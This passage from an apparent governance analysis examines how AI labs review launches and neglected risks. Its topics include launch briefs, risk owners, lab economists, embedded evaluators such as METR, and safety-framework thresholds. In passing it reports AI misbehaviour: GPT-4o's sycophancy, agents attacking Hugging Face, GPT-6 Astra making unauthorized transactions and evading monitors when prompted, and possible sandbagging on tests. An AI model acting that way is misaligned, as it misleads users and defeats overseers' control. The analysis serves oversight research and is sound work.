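OpenAI has partly kept its promise about communication. Its *Model Release Notes* include changes as small as a March 2026 update to reduce teaser-style phrases. However, entries for several February and March 2026 updates list no known limitations, and a January 10 cut in one model's thinking time appears in an entry dated February 4.

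OpenAI's commercial goals changed less than its tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, sent staff a message linking to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. They also describe real improvements in how ChatGPT treats people in distress, but it is hard to say how much of this came from changes to the launch process, because in the same months OpenAI changed how it trained its models, consulted more than 170 clinicians and faced wrongful-death lawsuits. There is also no similar company to compare it with that had the same failure and left its launch process alone.

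### How much power to give a warning

OpenAI did not report how often its testers had been uneasy about updates that turned out fine, and that rate matters for deciding whether an objection should cancel a launch or only delay it. Suppose testers object to 10 of 40 updates, and two of those 10 would have done serious harm (these figures are invented). If every objection cancelled the update, the company would lose eight good updates to avoid two bad ones, and managers would soon stop inviting testers who object. If every objection delayed the launch by two days for checking, the delays would total 20 days across the 40 updates. That seems worthwhile for a product with hundreds of millions of users, and probably also for an agent that moves money.

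Two days is often enough to test an impression roughly. In April 2025, for example, someone could have given the new model 50 bad business ideas and counted how many it praised. A named person should have to answer the warning in writing, and someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date should judge whether the answer is good enough, because otherwise "we looked into it" will usually be accepted.

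The user trial can help answer the testers' concerns only if it measured what they were worried about. A higher return rate is not evidence against flattery. If a tester thinks the refund agent wears customers down until they give up, a lower cost per complaint doesn't address that concern, because giving up also lowers the cost.

The team can also make the testers' warnings more useful. OpenAI relied on experienced model designers who knew its guidelines well, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to check. Giving testers a short list of named faults, with space to add others, would help. Testers should write down their views separately, before they see the trial results, because it is harder to object to a product once they know users like it. At least one tester of the refund agent should have worked in a call centre and be able to recognise when a customer is about to hang up.

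Testers see only a small sample, so a team might also replay old cases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes past conversations, replaces the old model's answer with one from the new model, and counts the faults. Across about 1.3 million conversations, a typical estimate of a fault's rate after release was off by a factor of 1.5. The method can't measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. OpenAI has also tried it on 120,000 of its employees' coding-agent sessions, using another model to imitate the tools so that nothing real would break. The refund team could replay last month's complaints and find wrong payments before a customer does. The replay would not reveal an unfilled post, because conversations about refunds contain no sign of one.

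Dashboards used after launch have the same limit, because they show only the harms someone has decided to count. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to a smaller model, o4-mini, in less than a week because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. But earlier that year its investigations team was looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, not for signs of distress, so the company did not see how many disturbing conversations ChatGPT was having.

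### A one-page brief for the refund agent

OpenAI now tests how often an agent makes unauthorized payments, leaks data or sends unapproved messages to outsiders. In deliberately difficult workplace tasks, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized transactions 6.8% of the time, down from 38% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A launch brief for the refund agent could borrow several of these measures. But they all concern things the agent does wrong, so the brief also needs a line for people who are harmed when the agent does its job well. The figures below are invented.

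| Line | What the meeting sees | Who answers | Effect on the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | 4 per 1,000 replayed complaints, down from 6 | Lead engineer | Stops it if the rate rises |
| Unapproved payments or messages | 1 per 1,000 replayed complaints | Security engineer | Stops it until fixed |
| Complaints closed too early | 30 of 200 closed complaints were owed a refund, up from 12 | Support manager | Stops it until fixed |
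| People who are not users | 400 posts a year left unfilled at clients, 500 expected with this version; 12 of 50 clients have given staff three months' warning | Head of client accounts | Limits it to clients that have given warning |
| Testers' concerns | Two of five testers think the agent wears customers down | Lead engineer, in writing | Holds it for two days |
| Client trial | Satisfaction up 3 points, cost per complaint down 20% | Product manager | Counts in favor, but can't settle another line |

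Showing these lines on one page makes it easier to see that the fall in costs and the rise in prematurely closed complaints may have the same cause. On separate dashboards, the product manager would see the lower costs as good news, and support would see the early closures as a small problem.

The brief's line on people who are not users will be the hardest to fill in because nothing in the product records them. Account managers would have to ask each client how many jobs it had left unfilled and whether it had told its staff about the agent. Some clients will refuse to answer, so the brief should give the number that answered and mark the rest as unknown. It should not say "no significant impact expected", because that wording is easy to copy from one launch to the next. If the wording hasn't changed in three launches, probably nobody has asked the clients again.

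Every added line also takes attention from the others, so the brief should stay at one page even if people ask for more. A team that wants to add the agent's energy use might move the rate of wrong refunds to an appendix once it has been low for a year. The order of the lines may matter too, since Ocasio expected small details of a channel to have large effects. That would be a reason to put the client trial last, after people have considered the harms, though nobody seems to have tested this in launch meetings.

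The brief doesn't change who bears the burden of the lost jobs. Launching to 12 clients instead of 50 would cost the company a good deal of revenue, and a product manager with a sales target may well choose all 50. But everyone in the meeting would have seen the figures, and the minutes would record the manager's reason. If an auditor later found that the company had ignored the 500 posts, the auditor would know that somebody had raised them and could then examine the sales target.

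## Giving someone the job of a neglected risk

The launch brief for the refund agent names the head of client accounts as the risk owner, the person or team answerable for a risk. Here the risk is to call-centre jobs, of which clients leave 400 a year unfilled now and are expected to leave 500 with the new version. Naming an owner tells an auditor whom to contact. But the company pays the head of client accounts to keep clients, and the clients bought the agent to save on staff, so it may not help the call-centre workers much.

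An owner can do more with authority to change or delay a launch, a budget of time and money, access to what the team knows, and independence from the people whose work the owner may criticize. The table roughly compares four arrangements, though companies will differ.

| Arrangement | Authority | Budget | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in the product team | Can change the design if the product manager agrees | A share of the team's own time | Sees the daily work | Low, because the product manager sets the specialist's tasks |
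| Central responsible-AI group | Advises, or reviews launches where company rules require it | Its own staff, spread over many products | Sees mostly what teams bring to it | Moderate, since it is outside the team but inside the company |
| Research unit for societal effects | Usually none over products | Its own staff and data | Broad usage data, few launch meetings | Depends on who approves publication |
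| Outside assessors inside the lab | None, apart from what they can publish | Their own funds or the lab's | Whatever the contract allows | Highest, but the lab can end the contract |

A specialist who sits with the team hears about problems early. A labor specialist on the refund team could learn about the forty contracts from the salesperson and, before anyone has written the code, propose that the agent hand difficult cases to experienced staff. But if refund errors rise before a launch, the product manager will probably ask the specialist to test refunds. After a year of such requests, the specialist may be doing ordinary product work instead of labor work.

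A central group can add up a harm across products, and its members can displease a product manager without having to work for that person. But the group is usually small. If six people each work 220 days a year and cover 40 agent products (invented figures), each product gets an average of 33 days of their time a year, and the job-loss project in the earlier example needed 60. Product teams may also assume that the group has dealt with a problem that nobody has told it about.

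### Ethics roles and product managers

Complaints about ethics roles are older than today's AI agents. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) cites works on companies that promote an ethical image while profit motives keep their policies out of daily practice, including *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019). It also cites studies of practitioners who had unclear roles, too few resources and little power to act on their concerns, including *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova and colleagues, 2021). The 2019 and 2021 works appeared before ChatGPT, so they are more useful as history than as evidence about agent teams.

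Ethics workers and engineers in earlier studies often thought that product managers made the ethical decisions. Smith and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers, all in the United States and four-fifths of them in technology, and surveyed 303 people who worked in product management in several countries. The interviewees tended to see themselves as "guardrails", who uphold standards that senior managers set, rather than "gatekeepers", who decide on their own authority whether a product is fit to launch.

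One interviewee said, "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this." Another said that promotions depended on shipping products, and that stopping people from shipping without telling them how to move forward was a disaster for the company. Product managers have some reason to play down their power, because people with less power get less blame. Still, if engineers think the product manager decides and the product manager thinks a director does, naming the product manager as risk owner does little to settle who decides.

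In the survey, 77% said they or their team struggled with a lack of clarity about what responsible AI use looks like, and 37% cited a lack of incentives. About 47% had taken steps to protect data privacy, 25% had audited an AI tool, and 14% had done adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system misbehave. A fifth had followed none of the eight practices on the researchers' list.

Smith and colleagues then estimated how each practice varied with conditions at the respondent's workplace, adjusting for company size and industry. Depending on the practice, the odds were 1.9 to 4.4 times as high where leaders were committed, 1.8 to 7.1 times as high where the workplace had responsible-AI principles, and 2.2 to 14.4 times as high where it had a policy on generative AI. Clear incentives had a statistically significant link with six of the eight practices. The exceptions were protecting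 privacy and documenting how a system works, both of which a product manager can do alone with little effort.

The paper describes some practices as "up to fourteen times more likely", but that figure is a ratio of odds, which overstates the change in likelihood. If 5% of product managers at companies without a policy do adversarial testing, their odds are 5 to 95. Multiplying those odds by 14.4 gives a share of about 43%, which is less than nine times the original 5%. The overstatement is larger for practices that are already common. If 30% would take ethics training anyway, multiplying their odds by 7.1 gives about 75%, or two and a half times the original share.

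Those are still large differences, but they don't show that writing a policy causes testing. A company that worries about safety may do both. Respondents reported their own behavior. Only about half described their role as product manager, and many may use AI tools at work without building any. Google funded the research.

For job losses, the more serious limit is that none of the eight practices concerns employment. They cover fairness, security, privacy, transparency and accountability. A product manager with committed leaders and clear incentives could do all eight without ever asking a client about its staff. The study does suggest which requests a product manager could grant alone. Putting three months' warning into the rollout guide would take little effort, but launching to 12 clients instead of 50 would need support from senior leaders.

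Smith and colleagues also mention a 2022 study of German start-ups, by Sloane and Zakrzewski, which found that ethical practices succeeded where people treated them as both an individual and a shared responsibility. The start-ups drew on habits of group decision-making that are common in German companies and may be hard to copy elsewhere. But the finding is a reason to keep other people involved after one person has been given responsibility for a risk.

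### Economists who study job losses

Job displacement is a good test of research units because AI labs employ people to study employment. In December 2025 Wired reported, citing four anonymous sources, that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy. The sources said the change had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team, according to the article's opening, quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

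One of the two was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. In a parting message, he described a tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had widened the team's scope since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024. Both accounts could be true, because a team can study more subjects and still have trouble publishing unwelcome results about one of them. Knowing which papers OpenAI held back would help, but neither side seems to have named any.

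After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should not only raise problems but also "build the solutions". He argued that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, people expect it "to take agency for the outcomes". This is a reasonable position for a company that makes products, but it could become a reason to hold back a finding until somebody has a solution. Nobody has a full solution to job losses, so such a rule could delay research on them indefinitely.

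OpenAI has since brought in more outsiders. It lists three part-time economists in residence, three visiting graduate students, and 14 researchers or small groups in the first cohort of its Economic Research Exchange. The company describes the exchange as independent inquiry supported by its own economists. Professors with university jobs can probably publish bad news more safely than OpenAI's employees. But they may want the company's help with their next project, and OpenAI does not say in the list who decides whether they can publish.

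Anthropic's economists have publicly disagreed with their chief executive. In May 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. In July 2026 his head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant impact of AI on the American labor market so far and expected none to be noticeable within a year. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports McCrory's finding that unemployment had not worsened among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, Anthropic's model, relative to workers whose tasks they don't.

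McCrory's essay is evidence that an Anthropic economist can contradict the chief executive and keep their job. It is weaker evidence that the economists could publish bad news, because McCrory's finding suits a company that sells automation better than the opposite finding would. A nationwide comparison of unemployment can also easily miss 400 jobs that nobody refilled, particularly if the people who left found other work.

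In June 2026, Anthropic also pledged an initial $200 million for research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy. The money will pay for research trials and for evaluations of public policies that the company considers promising, according to *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (Huamani, 2026). The same day, Anthropic proposed government responses for three levels of disruption, starting with an unemployment rate of 5%.

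None of these accounts describes an agent product that OpenAI or Anthropic changed because of what its economists found. Such changes may have gone unannounced, but the economists' position makes them unlikely. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, retelling Wired's story, says Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. A paper on job losses will reach Lehane well before it reaches anyone who decides what an agent automates. Anthropic's fund is directed at public policy, which product teams don't make.

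Closing this gap might take little work. Anthropic's economists already measure which kinds of work people automate with Claude. If they produced the same figures for a single agent product, somebody could put them in that product's launch brief. The product manager might ignore the figures, but they would at least be available at the meeting.

### When a company breaks up the team

OpenAI had already reassigned its economists once before Cunningham left. Until October 2024 they belonged to AGI Readiness, a team that considered how the company and society should prepare for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, then resigned, partly because of limits on what he could publish, and announced that OpenAI was disbanding the team. The economists moved to Chatterji's team and the other staff joined various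 teams, according to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024).

Five months earlier, OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team, which it had created in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Both teams had well-known leaders and a subject the company called important, but that wasn't enough to keep either team going.

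Brundage's job narrowed before AGI Readiness was broken up, which may have been a warning sign. It had once included safety testing and current policy questions, but by the end it covered only the handling of future, very capable AI. Meyer suggests that losing the economists, after newly hired executives had taken over other parts of Brundage's work, may have been the last straw, though Brundage didn't say so. Someone who depends on a specialist group could watch for this kind of narrowing, which is easier to see from outside than a decision to close the group.

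Two teams at one company in an unusually turbulent year are weak evidence of how long such groups last. Companies close product teams too, and nobody seems to have compared the rates. Breaking up a team doesn't always end its work. OpenAI still has economists, and it has added many safety tests to its launch process since 2024. Moving the economists may matter more for their independence, because they now answer to a different boss, who has different reasons to publish or withhold their work.

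### Assessors who work inside the lab

An outside organization should be harder to dissolve than an internal team. Until recently, though, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. In 2026 some of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

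In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun work on these terms. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations, including METR. Apollo Research will look for models that try to undermine their developers' control, Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

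| | METR at Anthropic | Four organizations at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people | Six from Apollo for four months; a Transluce team for six weeks; METR and Goodfire teams |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff, without customer data, privileged legal information or, usually, details of model architecture | Selected models, records and staff, agreed separately for each assessment |
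| Publication | Anthropic can't veto it | Assessors write their own reports, but Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redaction | Limited to categories set in advance, but Anthropic decides what belongs in them | OpenAI can ask assessors to remove confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions |

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, by the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), gives the fullest account of Anthropic's terms. Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three levels. At the lowest, it chooses what they see and must approve what they publish. At the middle level, they see more and can publish without approval. METR has the highest level, which gives it roughly the same publication rights as the middle level but access like an employee's. Anthropic's staff may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk.

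OpenAI's terms are tighter. According to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can say publicly when the company has refused to confirm something. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, says that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce will give its complete findings, including those the public can't see, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

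OpenAI can also ask assessors to wait. The principles for outside assessors that it released in September include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense when a report describes a security hole that somebody could exploit. It is harder to justify when the finding is that a monitoring system misses a tenth of bad behavior, because the company may have launched another model with the same system by the time the report appears.

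Critics thought that OpenAI had promised more than this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for this work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Reading Slack matters for questions about attention. For example, the dispute over whether anyone had named sycophancy before the GPT-4o launch is partly about what staff wrote in a Slack channel.

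### What the assessors have found so far

METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of what access can achieve. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read the private version of the report. It was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and said the company might plausibly have exceeded that factor. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. An outsider with only the public report could not have discovered this.

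METR also reviewed Anthropic's August assessment of the risk that its models would do catastrophic harm. METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought this was due mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. Anthropic could still have blocked the review, because METR had agreed to the work before the October terms. The review came out without redactions, according to 春夏冬.

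The next report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was less open. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, which went beyond the fixed categories it described in October. METR had started the work in August, so older terms may have applied. METR could say that the redactions mattered and list much of what it had seen, but readers have to trust its judgment on the main conclusion.

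Anthropic also withdrew one of METR's planned checks midway, before METR had reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The check was meant to examine how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. It would have been the closest thing so far to an outside audit of a lab's attention, measured in computing power instead of person-days.

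The assessors are partly independent of the labs. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the November report but no other payment. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need the labs' money. But it can't do further assessments without their permission, and it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticizes redactions. One member of the November team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

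*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR is too small, its staff have close social ties to people at the labs, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The last point seems the strongest. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners represent a government that can order a bank to change what it does, while METR can only publish. METR has criticized Anthropic, so social ties probably haven't silenced it, but they may still affect which questions its staff think to ask.

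The assessors also cover less than the word "safety" might suggest. They look for models that deceive people, escape monitoring or behave badly during training, and none of the published assignments covers effects on jobs. So the people with the best access and the most independence are working on risks that the labs already take seriously. Even on those risks, they may miss part of an agent's behavior. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, has pointed out that the software around a model affects what an agent can do and that testing a complete agent is expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

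### Filling the job at the refund company

The company that makes the refund agent could combine parts of these arrangements (the details are invented). A labor economist from its central responsible-AI group spends one day a week on the agent, about 44 days a year. The central group pays for those days because the product team would be tempted to cut them in a bad quarter. The economist reads the account managers' notes, attends launch meetings and can hold a launch for up to two weeks. After that, the chief executive has to decide in writing. Once a year, a university researcher receives the figures on unfilled posts and can publish them without the clients' names.

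The product manager should still have to carry out whatever the company decides, such as giving call-centre staff three months' warning. Otherwise the engineers may conclude that employment is now the economist's problem and stop mentioning what they hear from clients. Privacy officers have had an easier time getting such cooperation, partly because laws require it, but the economist has no such law to cite.

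After a year, the auditor can check for decoupling by asking the economist for a list of requests and what happened to each. If the company refused all of them, the economist has little influence beyond the title. If it granted all of them, the economist may be persuasive, or may have learned to ask only for things that nobody minds. One or two launches that the company changed at the economist's request, despite some disadvantage to itself, would be better evidence that the economist has influence.

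The auditor should also check how quickly the company replaces the economist when they leave. If the post stays empty for six months but the company replaces a departing engineer in three weeks, the economist's job is probably a low priority.

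## Setting rules that force a risk to be reviewed

While the economist's post is empty, nobody at the refund company might bring up call-centre jobs. A partial remedy is a procedural trigger, a rule set in advance that forces a review or decision on a certain date, after a certain event, or when a measurement reaches a set level. Because people agree to the rule before they know which launch it will delay, it is easier to accept than an objection raised in the week of the launch.

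The best-documented triggers in the AI industry are in the labs' safety frameworks, which tie required safeguards to measured model capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also requires a public roadmap of safety goals, and its stated reason is close to Ocasio's theory. The company wants to force work that needs several departments, conflicts with commercial priorities and "would otherwise be challenging to appropriately prioritize and resource".

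### Dates, features and measured levels

The simplest trigger for a review is a date. Anthropic's policy requires the company to report on its models' risks every three to six months, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and a separate trust must approve it too. The policy gives nobody the power to skip a report, but the board can change the policy, and Anthropic issued five versions of it between February and July 2026.

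The easiest way to evade a review deadline is to hold the review and decide nothing. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year and "potentially update" it. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a new version between April 2025 and September 2026. It may have held the review and found nothing to change, but outsiders can't tell.

Scheduled reviews work well for slow harms, because they happen even if nobody has noticed a problem, but they work poorly for sudden changes. If the refund team reviews its agent on June 1 and lets it start rejecting claims on June 2, half a year may pass before anyone looks at the rejections.

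A trigger based on a feature, such as a new tool or a new class of user, covers that gap. OpenAI's framework requires a new assessment when a significant change makes earlier reports on a model out of date. Its examples include major new features and letting customers train the model further for their own purposes (fine-tuning). The framework also covers any agent that substantially extends what OpenAI's AI can do, even if only staff use it. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders settles unclear cases and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can act without the group, but OpenAI's board can reverse that decision.

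People can evade this kind of trigger by arguing that a change isn't significant. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the 2025 version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). An agent team can avoid some of these arguments by choosing a trigger that software can detect. For example, the refund company's permission system could open a review ticket whenever somebody gives the agent a new tool. A determined team could still avoid the review by adding the new power to an existing tool.

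Measured levels are harder to set unless the team already has a number to use. One IBM developer told Lee and colleagues that an IT agent performing below 80% was harming the customer's system, and used 80% as the minimum. OpenAI's framework has two levels for each capability it tracks. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. OpenAI's advisory group considers test scores but makes an overall judgment, so a high score doesn't automatically put a model at either level.

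That judgment matters most when a result is close to a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research can count as crossed if progress has doubled and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. Anthropic must then get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report on such a model. When a figure is as close to 2 as the 1.97 that METR calculated in August 2026, whoever does the calculation may also be deciding whether the outside review is compulsory. The model can also distort the result by doing worse on a test than it could. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this possibility in its assessment of weapons risks.

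A company can also rewrite a threshold before it becomes difficult to comply with. Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other companies don't. It argued that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

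Anthropic's argument may be right, but the company could have made it just as well in 2023, when it adopted the first version. It also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Anyone relying on a threshold should therefore find out who can change it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, so the people whose plans a threshold might delay can propose changing it.

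### Which risks have thresholds

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies. The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's and the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
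| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | No, under research | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that acts against its developers' wishes | Yes | No, but related abilities are under research | Yes |
| Persuasion or manipulation | No | No, removed in 2025 | Yes |
| Job losses and other diffuse societal harms | No | No | No |

A lab can answer "no" and still address the risk. Anthropic says it handles other concerns through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. But without a threshold, no test result obliges anyone to stop and decide, so whether the risk gets reviewed depends on the channels and roles the lab happens to have.

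### How persuasion lost one place and gained another

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, included persuasion, but the 2025 version dropped it. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion didn't meet these criteria, and added that many of the dangers of persuasion needed society-wide solutions.

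OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists replacements for the persuasion category, including its guidelines for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. These are real measures, but investigators can usually act only after somebody has misused a product. OpenAI also has a list of "research categories" for risks that need more study before it can set thresholds. The post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected that persuasion wasn't on that list either.

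OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update that flattered users ten days after it published the new framework. The two events are probably unrelated, because a test of whether a model can change people's minds would likely have missed the flattery.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, expanded its list of risks. Its first framework, in May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*). The September 2025 version added harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025), which was still on the list in April 2026. Listing a risk may have other benefits. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reported stronger security for three types of capability, apparently including manipulation.

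Within about five months, one lab removed persuasion and another added manipulation. This probably had more to do with how each lab defined a severe risk, and who helped write the definition, than with differences between their models. Neither lab has said much about who took part. Someone who wants a risk added should read the definition first, because evidence that a harm is common won't help if the definition requires it to be sudden.

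Google DeepMind's manipulation category is also narrower than its name suggests. The company classifies manipulation as misuse, so the category covers people who use a model to manipulate others. It probably wouldn't cover a refund agent that wears customers down until they give up.

### What a crossed threshold did at OpenAI

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the clearest case of a lab crossing its own threshold. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI had promised to stop developing any such model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

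On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused the internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and continued the others. It also began monitoring Astra whenever the model acted as an agent.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, gives some idea of the computing power and delays involved. The monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. A significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold, as was the largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns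 from rewards.

OpenAI restarted a large training run on August 28. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it formally rated Astra Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI released Astra on September 3 but at first let only a small group of testers use it for advanced security work.

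The threshold clearly directed attention. OpenAI linked the wider monitoring and some of the pauses to the rating, and it had written the rule 16 months earlier, before it had this model to defend. But a two-week pause in training followed a recent attack by its agents on Hugging Face, not the rating. Cyberattacks by a lab's own agents also threaten the lab directly, so OpenAI would probably have done much of this work without a threshold.

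It is less clear whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. It stopped some work on Astra but continued the rest while it was still strengthening the safeguards. A strict reader would call that a breach, but OpenAI could reply that it had specified suitable controls for the work it continued. OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical, but on August 18 it was still describing a revision as future work.

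OpenAI also judged its own safeguards. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor but could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. The release depended partly on that monitoring. The threshold made OpenAI publish a case for releasing Astra, but nobody outside the company had to approve it.

### Why job losses don't fit

Job losses would probably not meet all five of OpenAI's criteria. They are plausible, and across a whole economy they might be severe enough. But no test of a model closely tracks how many people its users will stop employing. Companies were also replacing workers with software long before today's AI, so the harm is new only if it is larger or faster than before. Job losses also usually happen slowly, and governments and employers can partly remedy them with retraining or income support. The criteria make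 sense for bioweapons, but together they exclude almost any harm that builds up gradually.

Each product also contributes very little. Suppose each of the 400 posts that the refund agent's clients leave unfilled each year paid $40,000 (an invented figure). Even if all the lost wages count as damage, the total is $16 million. It would take 12,500 such agents to reach $200 billion, roughly where OpenAI's definition of severe economic damage begins, so many teams could cross that threshold together without any one of them crossing it alone.

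A lower review threshold for each product would help, but the team still needs something to measure. Unfilled posts are a poor choice on their own because clients may report them a year late or not at all. The share of a client's work that the agent does is better because the product's logs already record it and it rises before staff numbers fall.

### A trigger for the refund agent

The refund company could require a review once the agent closes a set share of a client's refund complaints without human help. The next table shows three possible values for that share across the company's 50 clients. The figures are invented and assume that each review takes the company's labor economist two days.

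| Share the agent closes alone | Clients reaching it in a year | Review days | Posts already unfilled at each client by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 80 | 1 |
| 30% | 18 | 36 | 3 |
| 60% | 4 | 8 | 7 |

The economist has about 44 days a year for this agent, so a 10% trigger would produce more reviews than one person could do properly. A 60% trigger would need little of the economist's time, but most of the year's eight posts at each client would already be gone by the time it prompted a review. That leaves 30%, which takes up most of the economist's time but still gives some warning.

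The product manager and the economist should set the level before launch, when nobody yet knows which clients will reach it. When a client reached 30%, the economist would find out what is happening to the client's staff, and the head of client accounts would have to answer in writing. The agent would get no new tasks there until the client had given its staff three months' warning. Only the chief executive could waive this, in writing and for three months at a time, so that a waiver can't become permanent by default.

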